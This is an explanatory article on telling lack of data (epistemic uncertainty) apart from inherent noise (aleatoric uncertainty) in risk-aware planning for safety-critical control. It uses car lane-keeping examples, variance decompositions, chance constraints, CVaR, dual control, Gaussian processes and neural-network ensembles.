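# Lack of data and inherent noise in risk-aware planning for safety-critical control

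## What is the difference between lack of data and inherent noise?

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the sensors and sets what the motors or brakes do next. Control is safety-critical when a bad command could injure someone or wreck expensive equipment, as in a car or a surgical robot. Many controllers plan by using a mathematical model of the machine to predict the outcome of each candidate command, then picking one whose predicted outcome is good and stays within the safety limits. When physics alone does not give an accurate enough model, engineers fit one to recorded data.

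A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. For example, the data may cover the present situation so thinly that many different models fit them equally well. More information could reduce this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the machine and its surroundings, which means that even a perfect model could only give probabilities. More data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Risk-aware planning, which considers the likelihood and severity of bad outcomes as well as average performance, has to deal with both.

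### A car in gusty wind

Suppose a car has to stay in its lane in gusty wind, on a road whose grip nobody has measured. Four numbers describe its state well enough for steering: its distance from the centre of the lane, the angle between the car and the road, and the rate at which each of these is changing. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this state, with the front-wheel steering angle as the command.

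The wind pushes the car sideways in bursts. For scale, a simulated test in *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020) applied a side force of 1,200 newtons, roughly the weight of 120 kilograms, for six seconds to a car travelling at 15 metres per second. However many gusts the car has recorded, the record does not determine when the next one will come or how strong it will be.

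Grip is different, because the surface has some definite grip whether or not anyone knows it. Ojala (2026) explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that friction between tyre and road limits how a car can manoeuvre without losing control. Friction can vary drastically with snow and ice, and sensors can generally reveal it only when the tyres are close to sliding. A car driven gently can therefore cover a long stretch of road and record almost nothing about how it would behave in a swerve. Ojala's method keeps only the data from moments of high tyre slip and fits a Gaussian process to them, a statistical technique that draws a smooth curve through scattered points and gives a variance at every position along it.

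A learned dynamics model is fitted to data and predicts a system's next state from its current state and the action taken. For the car, each row of the data log records the state at one instant, the steering command, and the state an instant later. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded next states, usually by minimizing the average squared error. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a physics-based model provides most of the prediction and the learned part corrects for what the physics leaves out.

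A model can also combine physics and learning more tightly. In *CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026), a neural network reads a short window of a racing car's recent states and commands and outputs tyre and drivetrain coefficients for ordinary equations of motion. The simulated tests disturb the car with crosswinds, much like the gusts, and separately with vehicle parameters that do not match the model, much like the unknown grip.

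### How the planner uses the model

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller measures the car's state, uses a model to search for the sequence of steering angles that gives the best predicted path over a short horizon, applies only the first angle, then measures and plans again. The standard MPC controller that Ali and colleagues tested plans 15 steps of 0.02 seconds ahead, or 0.3 seconds of driving. Replanning corrects many errors before they grow, but it cannot undo a command that has already put the car beyond recovery.

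A cost function defines which plan is best. *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri, 2026) uses a cost that sums penalties over the horizon for the squared distance between the car's state and a reference path and for the squared difference between the steering command and a reference command. Safety limits are separate from the cost and define states that the car must not enter, such as the next lane or the verge, even if a path through them would have a low cost.

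### Fresh errors and repeated errors

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, illustrate the two definitions with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Nobody can say whether the next flip will give heads or tails, and studying the coin does not help. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. A person would put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases, so the odds alone do not show whether the uncertainty comes from inherent noise or lack of data.

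The two also affect predictions differently in a system that changes over time. Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* that random disturbance enters anew at every instant, while a parameter with a fixed but unknown value pushes every prediction the same way, so its error compounds. In the simplest case, where the errors from each step add up, a hundred independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre give a total with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, because they partly cancel. A constant error of 1 centimetre adds up to 1 metre over the same hundred steps. Gusts behave more like the independent errors, and a wrong value for the grip behaves more like the constant one.

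The car's estimate of its own position may also be off, and the equations may omit something that matters, such as the shift of weight between axles under braking. Sale and colleagues class both as mainly epistemic, although the label can depend on how the modeller frames the problem. They also argue that errors in the starting state often matter most over short prediction horizons, accumulated noise over intermediate ones, and wrong parameters or equations over long ones.

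*Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) deals with both reducible and irreducible uncertainty. It simulated a car that was travelling at 30 metres per second and had to stay within 4 metres of its reference line. The steering had a constant offset of unknown size, and the simulation also included a bounded random disturbance at every step. The controller kept a set of all offsets consistent with the measurements and removed those that each new measurement ruled out, while the bound on the disturbance stayed fixed. Each plan had to respect the limits for every remaining offset and every disturbance within the bound, so plans could become less cautious only as the set of offsets shrank.

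The terms come from engineering risk analysis. Stephen Hora applied them to hazardous waste in 1996, and Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen applied them to the reliability of structures in 2009. Hüllermeier and Waegeman recount that, in machine learning, Robin Senge and colleagues drew the distinction explicitly for medical decisions in 2014, and Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal advocated it for deep learning in 2017.

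### The law of total variance

Bujarbaruah and colleagues keep a list of possible values, but most work on learned models assigns a probability to each possible model. The posterior is the set of these probabilities after seeing the data. Before any driving, a wide range of grip values is plausible. Each informative measurement shifts probability towards the models that predicted it well.

The simplest case has a formula, a special case of the Bayesian linear regression that Schoellig and colleagues set out. If N measurements, each with the same noise variance, bear directly on one unknown constant, then

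1 / (posterior variance) = 1 / (prior variance) + N / (noise variance)

where the prior variance expresses how uncertain the constant was beforehand. As N grows, the posterior variance falls towards zero. The noise variance does not change. All this assumes that the right model is among the candidates: when Schoellig and colleagues fitted a curve with the wrong building blocks, the result was biased and its stated uncertainty too small.

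Let y be the car's sideways drift over the next stretch of road, and let θ stand for one plausible model. The law of total variance splits the variance of the prediction into two parts:

Var(y) = E_θ( Var(y | θ) ) + Var_θ( E(y | θ) )

Here E means an average, and the subscript θ means that the average or variance is taken over the plausible models, weighted by the posterior. Each model predicts a mean drift and a noise variance around it. The first term on the right is the average of the noise variances and measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the variance of the models' mean predictions. It shows how much the models disagree and measures epistemic uncertainty. The sum of the two terms is the total predictive uncertainty, expressed as a variance.

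The next example compares two sections of road, using invented but consistent numbers. The first is an open ridge that the car has driven ten thousand times in gusts. Every plausible model predicts a mean drift of about 30 centimetres, and the gusts scatter the actual drift around that mean with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, a variance of 625 square centimetres. By the formula above, ten thousand passes are enough to estimate the mean to within about a quarter of a centimetre.

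The car has driven a valley road only three times, too slowly to bring the tyres near their limit, so two values of grip remain equally plausible for a pass at normal speed. The mean drift would be 6 centimetres with good grip and 54 centimetres with poor grip. There is little wind on the road, so the noise has a standard deviation of only 7 centimetres. The two means each lie 24 centimetres from their average of 30, so the variance between the models is 576 square centimetres.

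| Road section | Passes on record | Average noise variance (cm²) | Variance of the models' means (cm²) | Total variance (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ridge | 10,000 | 625 | less than 1 | 625 |
| Sheltered valley | 3 | 49 | 576 | 625 |

The roads have the same mean and total variance, so a planner given only those two figures would treat them alike. Another thousand passes along the ridge would not change its figures. In the valley, a few passes that loaded the tyres harder could establish how much grip there is and cut the standard deviation from 25 centimetres to about 7. The mean would then move close to 6 or 54 centimetres, so the valley road might well turn out to be worse than its current mean suggests.

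Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, found the same masking in an experiment. They trained a neural network on 750 points from a noisy curve. The points were dense at the centre and the edges but sparse in between, and the strength of the noise varied along the curve. The total uncertainty did not pick out the sparse regions, but the epistemic part, which they measured here with entropy instead of variance, rose there. This one-dimensional toy problem illustrates the effect clearly but is weak evidence about cars.

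### Putting a number on risk

When predictions are probabilities, a rule like "never leave the lane" is unworkable because a strong enough gust always has some probability. A chance constraint instead requires the probability of breaking a safety limit to stay below a set value. Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri require their car to be in the collision-free region with probability at least 1 − ε at each step of the plan, where the designer chooses ε.

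Planners often turn this into a margin by requiring the predicted mean plus some multiple β of the standard deviation to stay inside the limit. With β = 2 and a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, the margin is 50 centimetres on both the ridge and the valley road. If the car on the ridge has 80 centimetres of room and a predicted mean drift of 30, it just satisfies the rule. If the drift follows a bell curve, the chance of leaving the lane is then about 2.3%, which would meet a risk limit of 5% but not one of 1%.

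Schoellig and colleagues tested such a margin on a simulated car that crosses hilly terrain under a speed limit. Without a margin, the car broke the limit. Raising β to 2 reduced the violations but increased the driving cost. The researchers then added measurements from a stretch of terrain that the data had missed. With β still at 2, the driving cost fell and the car kept to the limit. The new measurements helped because the uncertainty came from missing data, whereas more logging on the ridge would not have produced this gain.

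A chance constraint limits the probability of a breach, regardless of its size. It treats a wheel 5 centimetres over the line the same as a car in the path of a lorry. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, accept this for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but consider chance constraints unsuitable where outcomes range from mild to disastrous. Using the average cost doesn't solve the problem, because a rare disaster barely changes the average. They remark that planning for the worst case would keep an autonomous car in the garage.

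One of the measures they recommend is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 5% chance of an accident that costs 100, and otherwise costs nothing. Half of the worst tenth of outcomes cost 100 and the other half cost nothing, so the CVaR over the worst tenth is 50. Over the worst twentieth it is 100, and over all outcomes it is the mean cost, 5. If the accident cost ten times as much, its probability would still be 5%, so a chance constraint on accidents would be unaffected, but the CVaR over the worst tenth would rise to 500.

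Planners can apply CVaR to a safety margin as well as to a cost, and *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) links this to chance constraints. For example, the margin could be a car's distance to the edge of its lane, which becomes negative once the car crosses it. If the average margin over the worst tenth of outcomes is at least zero, then the best outcome in that tenth has a margin of at least zero, and so do all the outcomes in the other nine tenths. The car therefore stays in its lane with a probability of at least 90%. However, a plan can meet the 90% requirement without meeting the CVaR condition, because the car could still end up far outside the lane in the worst tenth of outcomes.

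## When does a planner need to know which kind of uncertainty it faces?

A planner may not need to know which kind of uncertainty it faces when making a single decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of uncertainty might be irrelevant when a system must decide immediately. They add that Bayesian statisticians often use this argument to defend using only ordinary probabilities.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, put the one-decision case into symbols. A planner chooses an action a without knowing the outcome z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) gives the cost of each combination. The best action has the lowest expected loss:

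a* = argmin_a E_p(z)( ℓ(a, z) )

Here p(z) is the predictive distribution. In a Bayesian model, it is the average of the plausible models' predictions, weighted by the posterior. For a given p(z), the formula gives the same result whether the spread comes from noise within each model or from disagreement between models.

Suppose the car from the earlier example will make one trip, by the ridge or by the valley road, and the cost is the square of its drift in centimetres. The expected cost on the ridge is the squared mean plus the variance, 30² + 625 = 1,525. In the valley it is 6² + 49 = 85 with good grip and 54² + 49 = 2,965 with poor grip, and the average of the two is also 1,525. A planner that minimizes expected cost therefore rates the two roads equally.

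Total predictive uncertainty here must mean the whole distribution, because the variance alone can mislead. The chance of drifting more than 80 centimetres is about 2.3% on the ridge but only about one in 20,000 in the valley, where even poor grip rarely takes the car far past 54 centimetres. This difference comes from the shape of the distribution, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. If gusts on another road pushed the car about 6 centimetres on half of all trips and about 54 on the rest, a planner facing one trip should treat that road exactly like the valley.

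Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that acts once. If the agent has fitted a parametric model to data, the posterior over the parameters affects its decision only through the predictive distribution it produces.

Controllers rarely work under such conditions. They use the same model for many decisions in a row and collect data as they go. They can often stop or call for help. Their posteriors may also be wrong.

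### Errors that persist

Suppose a learned dynamics model predicts a car's sideways drift one step at a time, and each prediction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The planner looks 20 steps ahead, and the car must end within 1 metre of the middle of its lane. For simplicity, assume the car makes no corrections on the way.

If independent gusts cause the drift, their variances add up to 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of 0.45 metres. Assuming a bell curve, the chance of ending over the limit on either side is 2.5%. If instead the air is still and the steering has a constant bias of unknown size, the bias pushes the car the same distance at every step. The standard deviation after 20 steps is then 20 × 0.1 = 2.0 metres, and the chance of ending over the limit is 62%.

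The one-step prediction is the same for the gusts and the bias, but a planner that drew a fresh error at every step would calculate a risk of 2.5% for a biased car whose risk is 62%. A planner that mistook gusts for a bias would be too cautious. It would set a margin of two standard deviations at 4 metres instead of 0.9, and so reject roads the car could drive.

A correct distribution over the whole 20-step path would contain the right figure, and the planner could ignore where the uncertainty came from. But many learned dynamics models predict only one step, and a planner that chains those predictions has to know which part of the error to redraw at each step. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit in simulations of a racing car. Each simulated run uses a single value for the tyres' grip throughout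 but draws a new disturbance at every step.

Gusts differ from trip to trip, so about 25 trips in a thousand will end over the limit, and the count will usually lie between 15 and 35. A bias stays the same, so it causes a breach on every trip if it exceeds 5 centimetres per step, and otherwise on none. The 62% is the probability that the car's bias exceeds this threshold. Likewise, if a thousand cars share the same bias, either all of them will breach the limit or none will.

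A single probability that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty can hide this. Naveed and colleagues tested a car whose true grip was at the very bottom of its controller's current range of possible values. Under a 5% risk limit, the controller selected a manoeuvre that had failed in 22 of 1,000 simulated runs, with grip values spread evenly over that range, and the tyres exceeded their force limit when the car carried it out. Under a 1% limit, the controller selected a manoeuvre with no failures in 1,000 runs, and the car broke no limit during the eight-second test. The 22 failures probably came mainly from low-grip runs. If so, the risk to this car was well above 2.2%, though one test at each setting is too little to establish that higher risk.

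*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) describes how epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and how an analysis that gets the type of uncertainty wrong may miss this dependence. Guidance on nuclear risk assessment from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, calls this "state-of-knowledge correlation". In a hypothetical example, two backup pumps of the same design have the same unknown failure probability, which is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Multiplying the average, 5%, by itself gives a 0.25% chance that both fail. But the chance that both fail is either 0.01% or 0.81%, depending on the pumps' shared failure probability, so the correct figure is the average of the two, 0.41%.

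### The value of information

Measurement can reduce the risk from the bias but not the risk from the gusts. Suppose the car measures its bias 99 times, each time with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres. The standard deviation of the bias then falls from 0.1 to 0.01 metres, by the earlier formula for posterior variance. If the controller steers against its best estimate, the remaining error over 20 steps has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The limit is now five standard deviations away, so the risk is below one in a million. Measuring the gusts 99 times leaves the risk from them at 2.5%. A car that faces both problems would start with a risk of 63% and could reduce it to about 4% with these measurements, but no amount of measuring could bring it below 2.5%.

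The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from deciding after seeing the information instead of before. Bickford Smith and colleagues build it into their definition of uncertainty, which is the lowest expected loss the planner can achieve with its present beliefs. The reducible part of this uncertainty is the amount by which new data should lower that loss.

In the two-road example, if the car could test the valley's grip before setting off, it would take the valley when the grip was good, at a cost of 85, and the ridge when the grip was poor, at a cost of 1,525. The average cost would be 805, compared with 1,525 for either road without the test, so the test is worth up to 720.

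When the car has several trips to make, one of them can serve as the test. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands the same way up, but nobody knows which way. Each has a 50% chance of showing heads on a single flip, so someone who flips only once and needs heads can choose either. Someone who wants as many heads as possible over several flips should flip the unknown coin first, keep it if it shows heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. Over ten flips, this strategy averages 7.25 heads, compared with 5 from the fair coin alone.

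These coins have the same prediction for a single flip but different joint predictions for two flips, because the chance of two heads is one in two for the unknown coin and one in four for the fair one. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions. Osband and colleagues then compared seven ways of training neural networks on small synthetic classification problems. The networks were almost equally good at single predictions but differed widely on joint ones. Their performance in a task of repeated choices correlated strongly with the quality of their joint predictions but not significantly with that of their single predictions.

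Data collection can go wrong when a planner considers only total uncertainty. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that sampling wherever predictive uncertainty is high may direct effort to places where noise is high and little is left to learn. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that, for one class of repeated-choice problems, the value of trying an option falls as its inherent noise rises.

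More measurements do not always reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Sale and colleagues note that some systems have hidden quantities that no amount of observation can distinguish. Uncertainty about these quantities is epistemic, but it persists unless someone adds a different sensor.

### Actions that steer and inform

Each command changes the car's state and also affects how informative the next measurement will be. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, studied this kind of problem in the early 1960s and called it dual control.

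Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, analyse about the simplest model in which both effects occur:

y = θu + e

The controller chooses the input u and measures the response y = θu + e, where θ is an unknown constant and e is noise with a variance of 1. For the car, u could be the steering command and θ the strength of the car's response to it. The measurement changes the variance of θ from P to P / (1 + Pu²). Starting from P = 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance at 1, an input of 1 cuts it to 0.5, and an input of 3 cuts it to 0.1. Larger inputs therefore reduce the uncertainty about θ more, but no input changes the variance of the noise.

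Most controllers ignore how their actions affect what they learn and act as though their current estimate were correct, a policy called certainty equivalence. This policy is optimal in a classic problem where the system has known linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, and the controller is unsure only of the system's present state. That uncertainty is epistemic, but the planner gains nothing by treating it separately because no steering command affects the accuracy of the state estimate. The planner does have a reason to gather information if sensor noise varies with the state, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) argues. For example, a camera might read the lane markings better from some positions than from others.

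In the 1970s, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that certainty equivalence is optimal if, and only if, past commands do not affect the estimation error. Wang and colleagues recount that Derpich and Yüksel later found a mistake in the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. They add that, in their own model, the certainty-equivalent input can be the best choice at a given step even when the input changes how much the controller learns, provided that the expected future cost does not depend on the input. This result covers one step of the planning calculation, not a whole plan. It fits the example of the two roads, where information was useful only because it could lower a later cost.

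Naveed and colleagues measured how much deliberate probing adds, using a simulated racing car that started with a wide range of possible grip values. A controller that kept the whole range took 244.85 seconds for a lap. One that narrowed the range using data from normal driving took 77.10 seconds. Their own method added manoeuvres chosen to reveal the grip, but only when it could verify that they met the risk limit and kept any loss in performance within a set budget. It took 76.40 seconds.

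Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from passive learning, and deliberate probing saved another 0.7 seconds. More probing was slower, and a controller with a large fixed reward for information narrowed the range the most but took 81.55 seconds. Simulated flights by a small drone with unknown air drag gave a similar ranking, although in one of the three scenarios the heavily information-seeking controller was more than three seconds slower than the one that learned passively.

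Racing probably favours passive learning, because a racing car loads its tyres hard anyway. Gentle driving on an ordinary road would reveal less about grip, so probing could be more valuable there, but sharp manoeuvres among other traffic would be harder to justify.

### Fallbacks

Many controllers can slow down, stop or hand over to a person. Simeone treats such options as extra actions, each with its own utility. If the fallback's utility is fixed and the posterior is sound, the argument for a single decision still holds, and the car should fall back whenever doing so has a higher expected utility than carrying on, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

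The source of uncertainty matters when the fallback brings in new information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman suggest that the distinction may be useful when a system can refuse or delay a decision. A local driver who knows the valley road can tell the car how much grip to expect, and in the example above that advice is worth up to 720. On the ridge, nobody can predict when the next gust will arrive, so handing over control helps only if the person is better than the car at handling gusts.

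The kind of uncertainty also affects whether retrying a failed manoeuvre is likely to work. A second attempt may well succeed if a gust spoiled the first, but if the cause was a constant bias, it will fail in the same way unless the controller has learned from the first attempt.

Whether a probing manoeuvre is acceptable depends on its possible consequences. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that operate computers and robots, notes that a degree of uncertainty tolerable before a reversible action may be unacceptable before an irreversible or safety-critical one. Naveed and colleagues address this by giving the car a fallback after every probing manoeuvre, a slow path along the middle of the track that they assume is safe for every grip value still in the range. The controller rejects a manoeuvre if too many simulated runs fail to reach that path.

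### When the posterior may be wrong

An action can be optimal under a planner's beliefs and still turn out badly because the beliefs are wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that such optimality does not show how well the beliefs match reality.

Data can test some beliefs far better than others. Ten thousand passes along the ridge show how often the car drifts more than 80 centimetres, but three slow passes through the valley cannot show whether the probability of poor grip should be 50%. That number comes mostly from assumptions made before the car set off. An engineer who assumed 80% instead would calculate an expected cost of 2,389 for the valley and send the car along the ridge. Comparing the two kinds of uncertainty shows which parts of the total rest on such assumptions.

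*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, explains that optimization during planning can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a hundred manoeuvres have the same true cost, and the model's estimates of that cost have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate will be about 25 below the true cost. Well-modelled noise does not cause this bias, because the expected cost already averages over it. A sound posterior would correct the bias by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, but a single fitted model does not make this correction.

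A planner can prepare for the worst of the different models instead of relying on their probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes the usual version, which chooses the plan with the best average performance under the least favourable plausible model. This requires separating the two kinds of uncertainty, since the planner takes the worst case over models and the average over noise. Rigter considers this natural when a system repeats a task many times, so that good and bad runs even out, but notes that the method disregards the risk of a poor outcome on any single run. That risk matters for a car, because later good runs cannot make up for a crash.

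Preparing for the worst model can also reduce performance in most cases to guard against an unlikely one. The 244.85-second lap shows how much performance can be lost when the controller never narrows its range. Some decision-makers accept part of that loss even when they trust their posterior, simply because they dislike unknown probabilities.

### Matching the response to the uncertainty

Sale and colleagues make the broadest case for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They write that in control the two kinds "demand fundamentally different actions", because acting on the system can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and they add that the usefulness of the distinction depends on the task.

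The claim holds for gathering data, as the drift example shows, but is too strong as a general rule. Slowing down or adding a safety margin can help with both kinds of uncertainty, although the right size and duration differ. A controller also has to learn how strong the noise is. After only a few gusts, a car's controller cannot reliably estimate how strong they get. More driving in the wind would reduce that uncertainty without weakening the gusts.

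| Response | When the cause is lack of data | When the cause is inherent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Useful if the data bear on the unknown quantity, could change a later decision and are safe to collect | Useful only while the strength of the noise is itself uncertain |
| Slow down | Gives time to measure and limits the damage, but gentle driving may reveal little about grip | Leaves more room to recover from each disturbance, and remains necessary as long as the conditions last |
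| Add margin | For a constant error, the margin grows in proportion to the number of steps, and it can shrink as data come in | For independent disturbances, the margin grows with the square root of the number of steps, and more data will not remove it |
| Hand over | Useful if the person or backup system has the missing knowledge | Useful only if the person or backup system copes better with the same disturbances |

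## How are the two estimated and carried through a plan?

A planner needs separate estimates of the uncertainty from missing data and the uncertainty from noise to respond differently to each. The law of total variance defines the two quantities, but computing them exactly requires averaging over every plausible model, which is impractical for a neural network, so engineers approximate them. The way a planner chains one-step predictions together can also change the spread of predicted outcomes severalfold.

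### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process dynamics model treats the unknown function from state and action to next state as random. Before any data arrive, the engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

Here σ_f² is the variance before any measurement, and the length scale ℓ determines how far a measurement's influence reaches. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, give the general formula for updating on data. For a single measurement at x₁ with noise variance q, it reduces to

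epistemic variance at x = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / ( k(x₁, x₁) + q )

Suppose the quantity of interest varies along a road, with a prior variance of 1, a constant noise variance q of 0.04 and a length scale of 10 metres. One measurement cuts the epistemic variance at the measured point from 1 to about 0.04. The epistemic variance is 0.65 ten metres further on and almost 1 at thirty metres. The model supplies both the epistemic variance and the noise variance directly.

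Because q is constant, the basic model cannot represent both a gusty ridge and a sheltered valley. Some versions let the noise vary, but Depeweg and colleagues expect them to fail when the noise distribution has two separate peaks. Smooth kernels also fit poorly where the dynamics change abruptly, as when a robot's foot hits the ground.

Computing time is another obstacle. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found that a Gaussian process controller slightly outperformed their neural networks at swinging up a pole on a cart, the simplest of their four tasks. The Gaussian process controller was too slow to run on the other three.

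*Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that Gaussian processes have been proven to give calibrated uncertainty estimates under certain regularity assumptions, while neural network ensembles have no such guarantee. It still uses an ensemble because ensembles handle large datasets and many dimensions better.

### Probabilistic ensembles

Chua and colleagues called their method PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. Each network in the ensemble outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every component of the next state. Training on squared error alone would teach it nothing about the variance, so PETS minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the network gives the recorded outcomes a low probability. For one component y, leaving out constants,

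loss = (y − μ)² / σ² + ln σ²

The first term penalizes a variance that is too small for the errors, and the second penalizes one that is needlessly large. If the squared errors average 0.04, the average loss is −0.61 with σ² = 0.01, −2.22 with σ² = 0.04 and −1.58 with σ² = 0.16. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error. A network can therefore learn how strong the noise is at each input, even though the data log contains only outcomes.

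A small change to the loss can remove this property. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released code of RWM-U, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The code draws a random prediction from each network's output distribution and penalizes its squared error. On average that penalty equals (y − μ)² + σ², so training pushes the predicted noise variance σ² towards zero. The RWM-U controller uses only ensemble disagreement, so this fault does not affect it directly.

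A single network cannot show epistemic uncertainty because it represents only one plausible model, so PETS trains five. It trains each network on N rows drawn at random, with replacement, from a log of N rows, so each training set repeats some rows and omits about 37% of them. The networks end up with similar predictions where data are plentiful but tend to differ where data are scarce.

Suppose five networks predict how far, in metres, a slowly moving car will travel in the next second. Their means are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8, and each predicts a noise variance of 0.04. The average of the means is 1.0, and the law of total variance gives:

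- aleatoric variance = average of the predicted variances = 0.04
- epistemic variance = (0² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) / 5 = 0.02
- total variance = 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06

The corresponding standard deviations are 20, 14 and 24 centimetres. Variances add up, but standard deviations do not.

The figure of 0.02 is rough. Some software divides by four instead of five, which gives 0.025. More importantly, even if the five means were independent draws from a Gaussian posterior, the standard error of the variance estimate would be about 70% of the true value. Real ensemble members are not independent draws, since they share a design and most of their data. In RWM-U they also share most of their layers, and Singh points out that their predictions can therefore differ only through the information those layers pass on.

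The aleatoric estimate is least reliable on out-of-distribution inputs. Chua and colleagues explain that nothing in the loss constrains the predicted variance far from the training data, and they saw it collapse to zero or grow enormously. They limited the variance to the range it takes on the training data, which prevents extreme values but does not make the estimate informative.

When Chua and colleagues compared types of model, ensembles of probabilistic networks, which capture both kinds of uncertainty, performed best on every task except cart-pole. Models that capture only one kind, either single probabilistic networks or ensembles without a noise output, came close behind, and a single network that captures neither was worst.

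### Entropy instead of variance

Variance is not the only way to measure the two parts. Depeweg and colleagues also use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a bell curve with variance v, the entropy H is ½ ln(2πe v). Their split is

I(y; θ) = H(y) − E_θ( H(y | θ) )

where θ again stands for one plausible model. H(y) is the entropy of the combined prediction and measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models' predictions measures the aleatoric part. The difference, called the mutual information between outcome and model, measures the epistemic part.

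In the example, each network's prediction has an entropy of −0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, unlike its variance.) The combined prediction has a variance of 0.06, so its entropy is at most 0.01 nats, because a bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. The mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, so it is at most 0.20 nats. Measuring in centimetres would add about 4.6 to both entropies and leave the difference unchanged.

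Depeweg and colleagues show that mutual information equals the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior after observing the outcome, so it measures how much the model should learn from a new data point. It also captures disagreements that the variance split misses. If two networks predict the same mean but one predicts ten times as much noise, the variance of the means is zero, but the mutual information is positive.

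A mixture of several predictions has no simple entropy formula, so Depeweg and colleagues draw many outcomes from their model and estimate the entropy from the distances between neighbouring draws. They warn that this is difficult in high dimensions. Their model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. It also takes an extra random input, drawn afresh for each prediction, which lets it represent noise of almost any shape. In one test, y followed either 10 sin x or 10 cos x with equal probability, a pattern that no single bell curve can represent.

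The accuracy of the split between lack of data and inherent noise depends on the accuracy of the approximate posterior. One way of fitting the network gave a split similar to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding sampling method used as the reference. Variational Bayes, a common method that takes less computation, did not.

### Keeping one model or drawing a new one

A rollout is a simulated run of a plan through the model. PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and draws each particle's next state from the distribution predicted by one of the networks. It can pick a new network for each particle at every step, which Chua and colleagues call TS1, or keep each particle's network for the whole rollout, which they call TS∞.

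Suppose each of the five networks makes the same prediction at every step, wherever the car is. If each particle keeps its network, the networks' average distances after ten steps are 10, 11, 9, 12 and 8 metres. The variance of these averages is 2.0, a hundred times the one-step figure. The noise is independent at each step, so over ten steps it adds 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, and the total variance is 2.4.

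Changing the network at every step repeats the earlier mistake of treating a steering bias as if it varied like gusts. The model errors partly cancel, so the variance after ten steps is only 10 × 0.06 = 0.6, and the standard deviation is 0.77 metres instead of 1.55.

Gaussian processes raise the same problem. Hewing and colleagues demonstrate it with the system

x_{k+1} = 0.95 x_k + θ + w_k

where w_k is fresh noise with a variance of 1 and θ is an unknown offset. The factor 0.95 pulls the state back towards zero, so errors do not grow forever. If θ also has a variance of 1, the long-run variance of x is about 410 when θ stays constant but only about 21 when each step draws a new one. Every single-step prediction is identical in the two cases.

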